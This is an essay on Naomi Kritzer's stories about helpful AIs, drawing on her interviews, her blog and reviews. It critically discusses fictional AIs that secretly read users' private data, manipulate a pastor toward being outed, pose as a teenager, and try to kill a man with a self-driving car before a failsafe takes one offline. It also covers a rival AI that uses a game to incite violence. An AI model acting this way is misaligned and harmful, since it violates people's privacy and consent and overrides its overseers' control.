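# Naomi Kritzer on writing a helpful AI: her interviews and blog posts about the CatNet stories

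## 2015 to 2016: "Cat Pictures Please" and an internet that wants to help

Naomi Kritzer (born 1973) is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy who lives in St. Paul, Minnesota. Three of her works feature an artificial intelligence that wants to help people and likes pictures of cats. It first appears as the unnamed narrator of the short story "Cat Pictures Please" (2015). In the young adult novels *Catfishing on CatNet* (2019) and *Chaos on CatNet* (2021), it goes by CheshireCat and secretly runs a social network. Kritzer has discussed the AI, mostly briefly, in a few interviews and on her blog.

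Her first story came out in 1999, and Bantam published five fantasy novels by her between 2002 and 2006, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Kritzer, Naomi*. In a 2020 Locus magazine profile, *Naomi Kritzer*, she recalled that her trilogy sold poorly and ended just as the economy collapsed. She fired her agent, could not find another, and became so depressed that she had trouble sending out short stories too. She told Kat Kourbeti of the magazine *Strange Horizons* in 2025 that a friend took over the submissions and pretended to be her agent. Throughout this period she also blogged, largely about local elections. She wrote on the blog that when people in Minneapolis and St. Paul call themselves huge fans of her work, they always mean the political posts.

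"Cat Pictures Please" revived the fiction career.

| Work | Published | Main awards |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat Pictures Please" (short story) | *Clarkesworld*, January 2015 | Hugo and Locus awards for best short story, 2016; Nebula finalist |
| *Catfishing on CatNet* (novel) | Tor Teen, November 2019 | Lodestar and Edgar awards, 2020; Andre Norton finalist |
| *Chaos on CatNet* (novel) | Tor Teen, April 2021 | Lodestar finalist, 2022 |

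Members of the World Science Fiction Society vote on the Hugo, and professional science fiction writers vote on the Nebula. The Lodestar is the young adult prize that goes with the Hugos, and the Edgar is a prize for mysteries. The series may include a fourth work. In *Naomi Kritzer's Short Fiction*, a list of her own stories, Kritzer describes "Prophet of the Roads" (2018) as possibly a very distant sequel, "if you squint".

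### What a search engine knows about its users

The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" is a search engine that has become conscious. An ordinary search engine keeps an index of web pages and returns those that match the words a person types. To rank them, it can also use what the person searched for last week, which results they clicked, how quickly they came back to try again and where their phone was. Suppose someone looks up "can't sleep", then "how to resign politely", then "one-bedroom flat". They may have told nobody that anything is wrong, but it would be a fair guess from the search log.

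A recommendation system is software that uses data about a person to choose what to show them next, such as a video, a pair of shoes or an advertisement. A common design records what each user looked at, bought or skipped, and finds other users with similar records. It then estimates how likely the user is to click on each candidate item and puts the most likely at the top. The system doesn't have to determine why the person clicks or whether the item would be good for them. Search companies use the same kind of records to choose advertisements and adjust results, so search and recommendation overlap in practice.

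Kritzer's narrator has all of this and brags about it. It knows where its readers live, work and shop, what they eat, and probably the colour of their underwear. "I probably know you better than you know yourself," it adds. It also controls the order of search results, which David Steffen, in *Hugo Short Story Review*, thought was the serious part of a funny story. He pointed out that search results aren't neutral, because an algorithm sorts them, and that changing the algorithm changes the online world people see. Without anyone being able to tell, the AI in the story can meddle in people's lives just by moving some results up and others down.

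Unlike the real systems of 2015, the story's AI takes an interest in the person using it. The AI, which narrates the story, explains that running a search engine doesn't require consciousness, and neither does guessing what somebody meant to type. "You need a consciousness to give them what they actually need." The rest of the plot follows from this distinction between what people ask for and what they need, because somebody has to judge what they need, and the AI appoints itself to do so.

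### Where the idea came from

Kritzer won the Hugo in August 2016. She spoke to Minnesota Public Radio within days, and Chris Urie (2016) interviewed her for the September issue of *Clarkesworld* in *Cat Pictures and Food Blogs*. She explained the story's origin in the radio interview, MPR News' *St. Paul author takes home the highest award in sci-fi*. She started with the stock phrase that the internet loves cat pictures and took it literally. "What if the internet itself had a consciousness?" she said. If it did, it would clearly love cat pictures. The interviewer adds another source, the weird corners of the web that a writer stumbles into while procrastinating.

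The cats came first, which explains the AI's taste but not its kindness, since an internet that loved cats could still be indifferent to people, or worse. Kritzer went on to summarise the plot for MPR News: the AI "decides to take steps to keep humans from coming to harm", but it has no body, and "All it can do is try to manipulate people — and so it does." She chose an unflattering word for the AI's methods, but she doesn't explain here why she made it well-meaning.

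Kritzer doesn't describe the AI or explain why she wrote the story in her blog posts from the period either. One lists her 2015 fiction for people who might want to nominate it, and another, from early 2016, celebrates the Nebula nomination. She came closest to describing the AI in February 2017, when she announced the first novel to "fans of pushy, nosy, cat-loving AIs". In 2025 she said that she likes imagining somewhat brighter futures more than horrifying ones, but she was talking about her work in general, ten years after the story, so the remark is weak evidence of why she wrote it.

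The notes to *Episode 269* (2025) of the podcast Eating the Fantastic, an interview with Kritzer, mention her surprise at the way "Cat Pictures Please" went viral.

### Looking for a moral code

"I don't want to be evil," the story begins. "I want to be helpful." These lines express the narrator's view, not Kritzer's own hope for AI. The narrator has a high opinion of its own judgement, which the following pages give the reader several reasons to doubt. The lines may also be a joke about an employer. In the opening paragraph, which the fiction podcast Escape Pod reprinted, the narrator says it was born in the labs of a large corporation in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. Google's well-known motto was "Don't be evil".

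The narrator knew at once on waking that it wanted cat pictures. What it ought to be doing with itself was harder. Being helpful, it finds, is complicated, because there are so many "ethical flow charts" to choose from, one for each religion and dozens more besides. It feels a little odd consulting the religious ones when it knows that a team of programmers made it. (It is glad of the team. Frankenstein's monster had only one creator to blame.)

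Kevin Spicer traces the AI's search in *The AI Computer as Therapist*, a scholarly article about the story. The AI tries the Ten Commandments and the Eightfold Path, the Buddhist list of right conduct. It also tries Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which his fictional robots must obey. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. None of these codes helps much, because each was written for beings with bodies and includes rules, such as the commandment against adultery, that have little relevance to a search engine.

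In her radio summary, Kritzer talks about humans "coming to harm", which is close to the wording of Asimov's first law. The law's clause about inaction is the troublesome part for a machine like this one. A robot in a room can see one person about to fall down the stairs, but the AI can see into millions of lives at once, and in most of them something is going wrong that it could perhaps prevent. If it took the rule seriously, it would be interfering everywhere, all the time.

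Next the narrator reads fiction about AIs. It finds that most of them are evil, gives figures to support this, and cites HAL from *2001*, Skynet from *The Terminator* and the Matrix from *The Matrix*. It loves one exception, "Maneki Neko", a 1998 story by the American writer Bruce Sterling in which networked computers run a gift economy in Tokyo. A man's handheld device tells him to buy two coffees, then to give the spare one to a stranger outside who looks down on his luck. People follow these instructions without asking why, and everyone receives gifts. Kritzer's AI admits that it likes the story because "all the people in it do what the AI tells them to do", and calls its fondness wish-fulfilment.

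The network in Sterling's "Maneki Neko" also harasses an opponent, which ought to worry the future clients of Kritzer's AI. Louise Hashimoto, a visiting American prosecutor, has helped to shut down one of these networks, and small bad things have kept happening to her since. Her toilets don't flush, her letters go astray, and strangers block her way when she is in a hurry. The machines that arrange the kindnesses arrange these troubles too, through the same obliging people. The one model of a good AI that Kritzer gives her narrator is a system that rewards people who go along with it and torments someone who doesn't. There is no record of whether she meant readers to notice this.

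### Stacy, Bob and Bethany

With no code to follow, the AI starts on individual people. There are three.

Stacy has untreated depression. She also hates her job and has a roommate who never washes the dishes, and the AI suspects that both are part of the cause. It tries to steer her towards a therapist and a better job. Stacy sees the therapist and, with some help from the AI, finds a job she loves.

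Bob is the pastor of a very conservative church, where he preaches against same-sex marriage. The AI knows that he watches a lot of gay pornography and regularly reads personal ads on the classified-ads site Craigslist from men looking for casual sex with men. It has consulted the research, and "legitimate studies all have the same conclusions": gay men stay gay, and they are much happier once they are out. The AI therefore decides that Bob should come out. Since he shows no sign of doing so, it tries to nudge him towards men on Craigslist who might know him in real life, so that he will be outed.

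The result is good, though not quite what the AI had planned. Bob sleeps with a man who recognises him, keeps his secret and talks him into telling his wife. Bob then moves to Iowa with the cat, takes a job at a liberal Methodist church, volunteers at a homeless shelter and starts seeing a liberal Lutheran. The AI counts this as a success. But the decisive act was Bob's conversation with a man who could have ruined him and chose not to, and the AI had no way to guarantee that a different man wouldn't have phoned the congregation.

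The AI can't help Bethany. She has depression too, undiagnosed, and a boyfriend who isn't much good, and she doesn't pay her bills. When her money runs out and her family won't support her, she sets up a fundraising page. Strangers give, and she spends the money on expensive shoes that seem to hurt her feet. The AI tries without success to get her to a therapist, and it finds her baffling. "If she would just let me run her life for a week," it complains, or even for a day, it would book the therapy, pay the bills and sort out her closet.

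By the end, the AI decides that helping people one at a time is too unreliable and starts running a dating service. It also keeps looking through people's social media and bank accounts without asking, because it believes they agreed to this by default. In return for its help, it wants only cat pictures and for people to "actually act in [their] own interest occasionally".

### Help that nobody asked for

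Paternalism means interfering in someone's life for their own good without asking them. The AI does this in all three cases, but they are not equally bad. Stacy can ignore a search result and turn down the therapist or the job, so the AI has done little more than show her options, although it chose them after reading all her mail. Bob gets no such chance. He has been deciding for years to keep his secret, and the AI's scheme is meant to override that decision. Bethany does get the chance to refuse, and when she takes it, the AI wishes it were in charge of her.

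Spicer objects mainly to the AI's certainty. He reads the story through the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who warned therapists against believing that they know what is good for a patient, and against "wanting what is good for the patient to too great an extent." On this view, people are often attached to the habits that make them miserable, and those habits also help hold their lives together. A helper who hears everything as a report on happiness or unhappiness will miss this, as the AI misses whatever the shoes mean to Bethany. The objection has force even for readers who don't accept Lacan, because the AI knows what Bethany bought but has no idea why. Ordinary recommendation systems have the same gap.

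Spicer also wonders whether the AI resembles a bad therapist who tells clients what they want to hear. That seems wrong, since Bob doesn't want to hear what the AI tells him. To its credit, the AI, though confident, also keeps trying to send Stacy and Bethany to human therapists, which Spicer himself takes as a possible sign that it knows its limits.

Jessica King, in *Kindness Constructed in Technology*, is much less critical. She sees in the story an old wish come true, an AI that improves people's lives "without terrorizing, manipulating, or harming them". But the AI does manipulate people. Kritzer told a reporter that this is all it can do, and the plan for Bob is manipulation by any definition. King also argues that the humans in the story are helpless without technology to rescue them. That fits Stacy well enough, but another person persuaded Bob, and Bethany's situation doesn't change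 even though she has the AI's full attention.

### The first reviewers

Most early readers found the story cheerful. Skiffy and Fanty's *Short and Sublime*, a round-up from the month the story appeared, described it as optimistic science fiction about a benevolent search engine and humans "too hapless to help themselves". Steffen thought the AI very likeable and easy to root for. Two reviewers from January 2015 had reservations worth checking against the plot.

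Lois Tilton, in *Locus Online*, called the story "amusing" and "lite", and stressed "how easily good intentions can backfire". Strictly, the AI's intentions don't backfire. By its own count, two of the three people end up better off, and though it failed to improve Bethany's life, nothing suggests that it made her life worse. Tilton's point applies better to what nearly happened to Bob. Under the AI's plan, he could have lost his marriage, his pulpit and his privacy in one evening, against his will, and it turned out well because a stranger was tactful. Everything we know about these outcomes also comes from the AI that caused them.

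Charlotte Ashley, in *Apex Magazine*, liked the AI's "warm, human voice" and its "fundamental sense of goodwill", but complained that it is "improbably US-centric" and ignores larger problems in the world. "Improbably" is fair, because people all over the world use search engines, yet the AI picks an American pastor who uses Craigslist and two women whose troubles would be ordinary in any American city. The story partly accounts for this, since Californians built the AI and an American company's product might well come with American preoccupations. The AI's reading does extend to Buddhism and a story set in Tokyo.

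Her second complaint is harder to answer. The AI knows about larger problems. It remarks that people say they believe in feeding the hungry, then volunteer at a soup kitchen once in a while or write one cheque a year and "call it good". The same criticism could apply to the AI. Kritzer's point that it has no body and can only act by influencing people explains why it doesn't deliver food. But the AI can rearrange what millions of people see, and it thinks they give too little, so her point doesn't explain why it uses that power to find Stacy a new job and never to move a food bank to the top of the page.

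## 2017 to 2021: CheshireCat's personality and the social network in the novels

Tor announced the first novel in February 2017, six months after the story won its Hugo. On her blog, Kritzer promised a social network that revolves around cat pictures and said the book was "going to be AWESOME". In the announcement, on the publisher's site Tor.com (now called Reactor), she described the book more soberly, and without mentioning the AI, as a story about "how people build connections and friendships in adverse situations".

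Susan Chang, the editor who acquired the book for Tor Teen, said in a statement that the AI narrator's voice had drawn her in. She and her colleagues thought the story was a perfect premise for a young adult novel, and they were thrilled when Kritzer "agreed to write it". It sounds as if the publisher asked for the book. If so, Kritzer brought the AI back partly because an editor liked its voice.

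At this stage the AI was going to call itself Alice. By publication in November 2019 its name was CheshireCat, also from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the Cheshire Cat can fade until only its grin is left. The name suits a character without a body. Kritzer has not publicly explained why she changed it.

### One AI in every chat room

The search engine in "Cat Pictures Please" influenced strangers one at a time by changing what they saw. In the novels, CheshireCat runs CatNet, where people share animal pictures and talk in small groups called clowders. One of its users is Steph, a sixteen-year-old whose mother moves her to a new town every few months to hide from her violent father, Michael. Her friends on CatNet are the only ones she keeps when she moves.

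Kritzer told Andrea Johnson in *Interview with Author Naomi Kritzer* (2018) that the AI assembles the clowders and "stocks them with people who seem likely to get along". In effect CatNet is a recommendation system for people, but its administrators assign each user to a group, while users of ordinary social networks can ignore suggestions about whom to follow. Kat Hooper, in Fantasy Literature's *Catfishing on CatNet*, noticed that Steph's small clowder is so sexually diverse that it looks like a coincidence until the reader learns how the group was formed.

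The members of a clowder help each other, whereas the AI in the 2015 story had to do all the helping itself and made no progress with Bethany. In the opening chapter of the sequel, reprinted in BingeBooks' *Chaos on CatNet*, CheshireCat believes it is very good at finding people who will make friends and support each other. Its comment on romance is "tried that, too many things went wrong", which seems to be all we hear about the dating service the AI started at the end of the short story.

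CheshireCat also moderates the chat groups, which means enforcing the rules, calming quarrels and removing people who misbehave. CatNet appears to have a team of moderators, but CheshireCat plays all of them. It also has a persona in every clowder, where, as Kritzer told Johnson, it "just pretends to be whatever everyone else is". In Steph's clowder it pretends to be a teenager. CheshireCat therefore chooses the members, moderates them and chats as one of them, and any complaint about it to a moderator would go to CheshireCat itself.

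A search engine has users, but CheshireCat has friends, and at the start of the first novel none of them know what it is.

### Where the personality comes from

In the first novel's opening chapter, printed in Den of Geek's *Exclusive Excerpt & Cover Reveal*, the AI tells "you" what it knows about you. It knows about your embarrassing collection of patterned duct tape and the special yarn you keep bookmarking projects for. It thinks you would sleep better if you turned off your screens at ten. It still knows where you are if you have switched off your phone's location data, but says it is "just too polite to point it out to you."

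The narrator of the 2015 story bragged in much the same way. CheshireCat has more to brag about, because people have since filled their homes with internet-connected cameras, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners. It once spent a week analysing the world's washing-machine data and learned mainly that people ignore the washing instructions. But it is much less sure of itself than its predecessor, which thought it could fix Bethany in a week. "I do not entirely understand people," it admits, and it cannot work out why parents would point a camera at a sleeping baby. The chapter ends with CheshireCat saying "Sometimes I wish somebody knew me," a wish the earlier narrator never expressed.

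Kritzer has named few sources for CheshireCat, and the main one is her own earlier story. In her blog post *CATFISHING ON CATNET coming November 19th* (2019), she said that the story's narrator is also one of the novel's viewpoint characters, so whatever went into the first AI also went into CheshireCat, including the joke about an internet that loves cats. She described its temperament as "pushy" and "nosy". She also told Johnson that the novel is about online friendships and "all the weird things people will do with technology", which would explain the washing machines. In Locus she mentioned *Max Headroom*, a 1980s television series with an AI character, but only as a model for the setting. In describing the sequel's afterword, Hidden in Pages' *Review* (2025) and Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *Logging Back In To CatNet* (2021) mention the events of 2020 in Minneapolis but not the AI.

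The likeliest source for CheshireCat's personality is Kritzer's own youth online, though this is inference. According to her biography at Tor Publishing Group, she has been making friends online since her teens, when she dialled up at 2400 baud. A modem of that speed carries a couple of hundred characters a second, which is enough for conversation, but a small photograph of a cat would have taken several minutes. People met through text and couldn't see each other's age or appearance, so a bodiless AI would have passed easily. Ellen Cheeseman-Meyer (2019) wrote in *The Internet Is Watching You, and It Really Wants to Help* that, for readers of a certain age, CatNet is a monument to the young internet, where isolated people found others like themselves and felt safe. That explains the setting better than it explains CheshireCat, but the character's loneliness and delight in company could well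 have the same source.

Kritzer's election blog is another possible source for CheshireCat's personality, though a more speculative one. In 2004 she began looking up obscure candidates before voting, and posted her notes in case her friends could use them. She called her picks endorsements because it amused her. By 2018 she had a large local audience, which she found odd because, as she told Johnson, she was just someone with a blog, a long political memory and "a facility with Google Search". She is somewhat like a helpful search engine in that she looks things up and tells people what would be good for them, though she hasn't drawn the comparison herself.

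CheshireCat reminded the blogger owlmoose (2020) of the Machine in the television series *Person of Interest*, a surveillance system that also learned to value individual lives and grew fond of particular people. There is no sign that the series influenced Kritzer. Tadiana Jones, the second reviewer at Fantasy Literature, wrote that CheshireCat never quite felt like an AI to her because it is so chatty and human. She decided that this was deliberate, since the novel treats a self-aware AI as a person like any other.

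### The robot that taught sex education

The clearest case of CheshireCat acting for a user begins as comedy. A robot teaches sex education at Steph's new school in Wisconsin. Kritzer told Johnson that this is partly because the school can control exactly what a robot tells the students. When they ask about birth control or homosexuality, the robot tells them to discuss it with their parents. Steph and her new friend Rachel hack the robot with help from the clowder, and CheshireCat teaches the class instead.

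Kritzer called this scene one of her favourites in all her work. It reflects her own opinions: in the same interview with Johnson, she urged people to vote in school board elections so that children get medically accurate sex education that covers consent. The help is also less paternalistic than anything in "Cat Pictures Please", because CheshireCat was answering questions the students had asked, although the school had not agreed to it.

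Then the lesson gets into the news, and the coverage threatens to show Michael where his daughter is. Jones calls this a domino effect. CheshireCat knew a great deal about Steph and presumably could have worked out that a funny story about a hacked robot would spread, but it missed the danger. It describes this weakness in the first chapter, saying that having access to knowledge doesn't always mean understanding things.

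CheshireCat tells Steph what it is. A few days later, it decides to run Michael over with a self-driving car to protect her, which it later calls a "possibly rash decision." Annette, the programmer in Boston who still monitors the AI, then takes it offline because she fears it might be dangerous. According to TV Tropes, she had installed a failsafe to cut it off from the internet if it ever did harm.

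Steph tells the rest of the clowder the secret, and they help her get to Boston, where they persuade Annette to reconnect CheshireCat. Michael also turns up there with a gun and goes to jail. After arranging for people to look after each other, the AI needs them to look after it, which fits well with Kritzer's 2017 description of the book. Annette still had a point, because from her perspective a program had just used a car as a weapon, and the people vouching for it were teenagers it had befriended under a false identity.

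### Watching people for their own good

One could object that CheshireCat is a surveillance system that happens to be nice. Jones comes close to saying this when she describes the character as a mix of "sophisticated cyber-surveillance" and a "naïve eagerness to help". Readers forgive the surveillance because CheshireCat is lovable and Michael is frightening, but neither makes it acceptable to read a stranger's email.

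CheshireCat's secrecy is hard to defend. Catfishing means inventing an online identity to deceive someone, often into a romance. Cheeseman-Meyer says the novel contains no catfishing because nobody fakes a romance. Hooper uses a wider definition, a fake persona created to befriend or trick people, and finds several examples. By her definition, CheshireCat is surely catfishing, since it poses as a teenager among real teenagers. If a human administrator did that, parents would call the police. But CheshireCat wants only the teenagers' company, and the deception hurts it as well. In Green Man Review's *Naomi Kritzer's Catfishing on CatNet*, Kit Harding says CheshireCat and Steph bond because each has a secret that rules out an honest friendship.

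The sequel addresses consent directly. Seventeen people, all in Steph's clowder, now know about the AI, and most of them have installed an app that shows a "welcome sign" when they don't mind CheshireCat listening through their phones. CheshireCat explains that it could listen through practically any phone without the app, but it doesn't want to intrude on its friends. This is an improvement on the AI in the 2015 story, which thought people had consented by default.

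The friends' consent is also limited, because it doesn't cover the people around them. CheshireCat has learned this way that adults tell teenagers things that aren't true, and those adults never installed an app. Some friends switch the sign off whenever their parents start yelling. CheshireCat has noticed the pattern, so it learns something about their homes even from their refusals. The many CatNet users outside this clowder still don't know who is moderating them. CheshireCat says it hasn't worried about Michael's privacy at all. Most readers will sympathise in his case, but the resulting rule is that CheshireCat respects the privacy of people it likes. According to TV Tropes, when Steph complains about an awful English teacher in the first book, CheshireCat goes digging in the woman's internet history.

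Good intentions don't guarantee good results either. Harding suggests "the road to hell is paved with good intentions" as a subtitle for the novel. She points to a prank that backfires in ways nobody involved predicted, after CheshireCat diverts a shipping drone to send Steph and her friends the materials. In a much darker scene, CheshireCat is spying on Michael through the devices in his house and hears him beating his partner. It can't stop him, and the police would arrive too late. Harding concludes that knowing everything is useless without the ability to act and the judgement to choose the right action. She reads the book as the coming of age of an adolescent AI alongside an adolescent girl. That reading is sympathetic and probably close to the book's spirit, but unlike most adolescents, CheshireCat has access to everybody's email while it is still learning.

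### The Mischief Elves

*Chaos on CatNet* gives the same powers to another AI. Steph has already begun to suspect that one exists, because while CheshireCat was offline, somebody emailed her Annette's address and sent members of the clowder the money to reach Boston. Then CheshireCat gets an anonymous message: "I know who and what you are." If Steph's theory is right, the second AI first appears in the story by helping her and her friends.

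Steph now lives in Minneapolis, where she makes friends with Nell, a girl who grew up in a Christian cult. A classmate recruits them both to Mischief Elves, a phone game that awards points for real-life pranks. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Chaos on CatNet* (2021), the game assigns each player personalised tasks, and Nell recognises the interface because her sect used a similar app. CheshireCat sees how much information the game is collecting and begins to suspect that another AI is involved. Somebody is using games and social media to stir up violence.

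The method depends on dividing up the work so that each player sees only their own task. In an invented example, an app asks one player to photograph a house, another to paint a symbol on its door, and a third to tell the neighbours that a gang is marking houses. The first two tasks are silly, and the third might pass for public-spirited. Together they frighten the neighbours, and frightened neighbours will accept tasks they would have refused a week earlier. Personal data makes the method more effective because the app can offer each task to the person least likely to refuse it. CheshireCat uses the same kind of knowledge to guess who will like whom when it puts people into clowders.

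The network that Kritzer's first AI admired in "Maneki Neko" works the same way. Kirkus Reviews finds that the plot raises "chilling questions" about free will. The players bring about a result that none of them chose, even though nobody forces them to do anything.

The reviewer at Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog calls this the other side of the same coin, and links the second AI's methods to destructive religion and to groups like QAnon, the American conspiracy movement. The reviewer also sees clear parallels with the part that social media algorithms played in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The attack can't have been a source, since Kritzer had handed in a full draft before February 2020. The dates don't rule out QAnon, and she had certainly met conspiracy politics by then, having come across a candidate for Minnesota attorney general whose website was full of it. But both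 links are the reviewer's. The reviewer also found the ending a little too convenient and wondered what had happened to the big scary robot army.

Kritzer has said little about the platforms behind all this. When she described the sequel on her blog in April 2021, she mentioned a cold snap, a robot, Nell's new household and a grandmother who steals a car. She left out the second AI and its apps, perhaps to avoid spoiling the plot. She told Locus in 2020 that people were "doomscrolling social media instead of reading", although they knew reading would make them feel better. She complained about the habit without blaming any company's algorithm. In December 2021 she was due to appear on a convention panel about social media, including "whatever the Algorithm is", but there is no record of what she said there.

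### Twenty minutes into the future

Kritzer told Locus that she wanted *Catfishing on CatNet* to feel "believably near future", like the "20 minutes into the future" of *Max Headroom*'s opening line. Some of the technology, such as self-driving cars in ordinary traffic, didn't exist yet, but she wanted a "just-barely-over-the-horizon feeling". It helps the surveillance plot that the listener is invented but little of the equipment is. Readers in 2019 already owned the phones and baby monitors that CheshireCat listens through.

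A near-future setting can go out of date before the author finishes the book. Kritzer received her editor's notes on *Chaos on CatNet* on February 10, 2020, with a deadline around June 1. She lost most of two months to the pandemic. By late May she was nearly done, and was working on a section that includes rioting in Minneapolis, when a police officer there murdered George Floyd. She told Kourbeti that she wrote to her editor to say she would miss the deadline. The editor asked if she was safe, and wasn't reassured when Kritzer replied that the nearest fires were about a mile away.

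Kritzer's characters visit Uncle Hugo's, a real science fiction bookshop that had burned down. She asked her friend Lyda Morehouse what to do about a book set in places that no longer existed. Morehouse said, "Rebuild it. It's set in the future. Make the Minneapolis you wanna see."

In *My 2025 WisCon Guest of Honor Speech*, Kritzer (2026) lists what she imagined for the city in the novel, including a new Uncle Hugo's with solar panels on the roof and a rocket ship on the front, and a park named after George Floyd on the site of the wrecked police station. Unarmed community safety officers patrol the city. On a dangerously cold night, they find the heroine wandering outside, give her vouchers for a better coat and try to make sure she'll soon be indoors.

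These officers are looking after somebody who didn't ask them to, as Kritzer's AIs do, but they do it in person, and she can see who they are. Kritzer doesn't make this comparison, and in both accounts Morehouse's advice is about the city. Kritzer also doesn't say whether the events of 2020 changed how she wrote CheshireCat or its rival.

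## 2023 to 2026: a helpful app, cautionary tales and Kritzer's later remarks

*Better Living Through Algorithms* (Kritzer, 2023), published two years after the second CatNet novel, returned to software that improves people's lives. The story appeared in *Clarkesworld*, as "Cat Pictures Please" had, and won Kritzer a second Hugo for best short story, according to Glasgow 2024's *2024 Hugo Award Winners* (2024). It isn't a CatNet story. Its AI has no voice and no interest in cats, and for most of the plot nobody knows that it exists. In *Better Living Through Algorithms*, a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, the reader jenfullmoon (2023) called it somewhat reminiscent of the 2015 story. The AI in that earlier story complained that it could sort out Bethany if she would only let it run her life for a week, and in the new story people sign up for an app that does this.

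### What Abelique asks for and what it does

Linnea, the narrator, installs an app called Abelique because her boss, Keith, believes it will make his staff more productive. Setup takes over an hour, with questions about her sleep, mood, meals and goals. She ticks the goals Keith would like. The app wipes her answers, asks her to try again honestly, and offers her a usage report she can forward to Keith to make her look like "an obedient little worker bee". She admits that she used to want to learn to draw.

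The next morning another user phones Linnea an hour before she meant to get up and reads out instructions to start the coffee and open the curtains. When she tries to look at Twitter, Abelique sends her to a discussion board for artists instead. Before work it has her draw a dragon. Her drawing is bad, but it doesn't have to be good. A second stranger also phones before work to welcome her to the community.

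After that, the app makes dozens of small decisions for her, such as what to wear, what to cook and when to go to bed. It takes her budget into account. Her grocery bill stays the same, and the sketchbook and pencils it sends her to buy cost exactly what she has saved by taking the bus.

In return, Linnea has to make calls as well as take them. After two weeks she is waking strangers and reminding them about the dentist. When the free month ends, Abelique charges by rounding up her purchases, so a $3.95 payment becomes $4 and the app keeps the five cents. If the price is $1.25, the other 75 cents go into her own savings. The app may also give users who keep their commitments a coffee card in a rough week, or cover their bills after they lose a job. One woman quit her job because Abelique told her to, and the app supported her afterwards.

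The AI turns out to come from a lab at Temple University in Philadelphia, which gave it the goal of making people happier and watched what it did. Linnea's friend June objects that "You can't just tell an AI to make people happy." The answer is that the AI started from existing research, which shows, for example, that sleep and time outdoors help, and then tracked how much each piece of advice improved things. To find out whether bright clothes cheer people up, it could tell some users to wear something bright and others to wear something they had bought but never worn, then compare their moods. In the story, the researchers find that colour doesn't matter much and that people feel better in clothes they think of as special.

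Web companies routinely run comparisons like this, usually to learn which version of a page gets more clicks. Abelique has a different goal, which is unusual for a recommendation system, and it tells people to put their phones down. When Linnea loses interest, it asks less of her, whereas a system built to maximise use would send her more notifications. It also stays out of romance, a subject CheshireCat had learned to avoid.

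The lab's biggest finding is that people are happier when they have a community. Margo, Linnea's other friend and a freelance journalist, says we already knew that. Abelique acts on the finding by having its users do much of the helping. They make the phone calls and study videos of each other's closets to suggest outfits. One posts a parcel for Linnea because she hates going to the post office.

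### Why people stop trusting it

Margo calls Abelique a cult from the start, because people join and then do whatever it tells them. Linnea half agrees, but points out that nobody has told her to stop taking her antidepressants and that the app reminded her to pick up the refill.

Employers turn against the app next. Keith passes on a security bulletin and asks his staff to uninstall it. Linnea agrees that the privacy concerns are valid but doubts that Keith shares them. She thinks bosses have noticed that Abelique sends people home on time. She keeps the app on her phone under the icon of a menstrual tracker, which Keith will never open. Then newspapers run stories about the "shadowy" people in charge, with interviewees who make the users look like losers, and new sign-ups stop.

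Interest in the app surges when Margo exposes the lab behind the AI in a national newspaper. The publicity brings a crowd that includes pyramid sellers and people with a commission on meal-replacement shakes, and this drives Linnea away. One morning her wake-up call is a recorded advertisement, and she stops answering. Kristin, an artist she met through the app, says she left simply because she got tired of being told what to wear and eat.

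Abelique is less paternalistic than the AI of 2015, because its users asked for advice and could ignore it, but they had not agreed to be research subjects. A former graduate student from the lab defends the project by saying that it only ever tested which of two good things makes people happier. That compares well with Facebook's 2012 experiment on nearly 700,000 users, which hid cheerful posts from some of them to see whether their mood would drop. Still, telling someone to quit her job is a serious intervention, and she might have liked to know that it was part of a study. Linnea says that Margo's article "kind of glossed over the ethics involved", and the story does the same.

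### What lasts

When the app seemed likely to close, it steered its users to meetings in parks and coffee shops, where they swapped phone numbers and spare art materials. Months later, when Linnea's pencils are gathering dust, Kristin texts her to ask whether she misses painting. Linnea asks if the app prompted the text, but it didn't. They find four other people already drawing by a fountain in the park, along with an older woman with crayons. The woman worries that she has intruded on a club, and Linnea hands her a brush.

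Silverwolf (2023), in *Clarkesworld #200, May 2023*, wrote that the app changes society even as its use declines. Half a dozen people at a fountain are weak evidence for so broad a claim. Broken Engines' *A positive (maybe?) take on AI?* (2024), a blog review, seems more accurate in calling the app a small-scale case of AI going right.

In *How Naomi Kritzer's Science Fiction Strips Away Cyberspace*, published in Women Write About Comics, the critic Doris V. Sutherland reads "Better Living Through Algorithms" alongside Kritzer's "The Year Without Sunshine", which won the Hugo for best novelette on the same night. In that story, neighbours lose the internet after a disaster and replace their WhatsApp group with a noticeboard marked "Whatsup". Sutherland sees both stories as moving from the screen back to the physical world. She writes that the big twist in "Better Living Through Algorithms"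 is "the lack of a twist", because Abelique becomes more banal as readers learn more about it, and turns out to be an AI that advises people to go outside.

Her point about data privacy concerns the closets that people film for the app in the story. People already give apps a great deal of information without picturing it, and the filming makes this visible. Sutherland says that public suspicion follows from this. In the plot the connection is less direct, because the loudest complaints about privacy come from managers who have another motive. The managers are still right, which makes the episode more uncomfortable. An app that knows what is in Linnea's closet, what she earns and when her boss is out of the building could do her a lot of damage if someone else controlled it.

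Sutherland concludes that Linnea "left the algorithms behind", though she did so only after an algorithm had got her drawing again and introduced her to Kristin.

The story's date encourages readers to treat it as a reply to ChatGPT. Short SF Reviews' *Better Living Through Algorithms by Naomi Kritzer* (2023) mentions that *Clarkesworld* was then struggling with a flood of AI-generated submissions, and finds a more constructive use for such tools in the story. Sutherland acknowledges that the story doesn't address ChatGPT directly, but notices that its artists use watercolours and pastels and never an image generator. Kritzer is not known to have said where the idea for Abelique came from.

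### The Torment Nexus

In May 2025, Kourbeti asked Kritzer whether she took a positive view on purpose. Kritzer's answer is her fullest explanation of why she writes hopeful fiction, though it was about her fiction in general, not CatNet's AI.

"It's more that I write about stuff that I want to imagine," Kritzer said, adding that she prefers somewhat brighter futures. She acknowledged that cautionary tales have a place, but said that "a depressing number of people" will miss their point.

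Her example was a joke that began with a 2021 tweet by the comedy writer Alex Blechman. A novelist invents a dreadful machine, the Torment Nexus, as a warning, and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the machine from the famous novel. In Kritzer's version, the company is Meta and the novel is called "Please Don't Build the Torment Nexus". Science fiction writers still make the joke about themselves. Jemisin (2026), in *Text of my Grand Master speech*, greeted her colleagues at an awards banquet as "fellow authors of the Torment Nexus".

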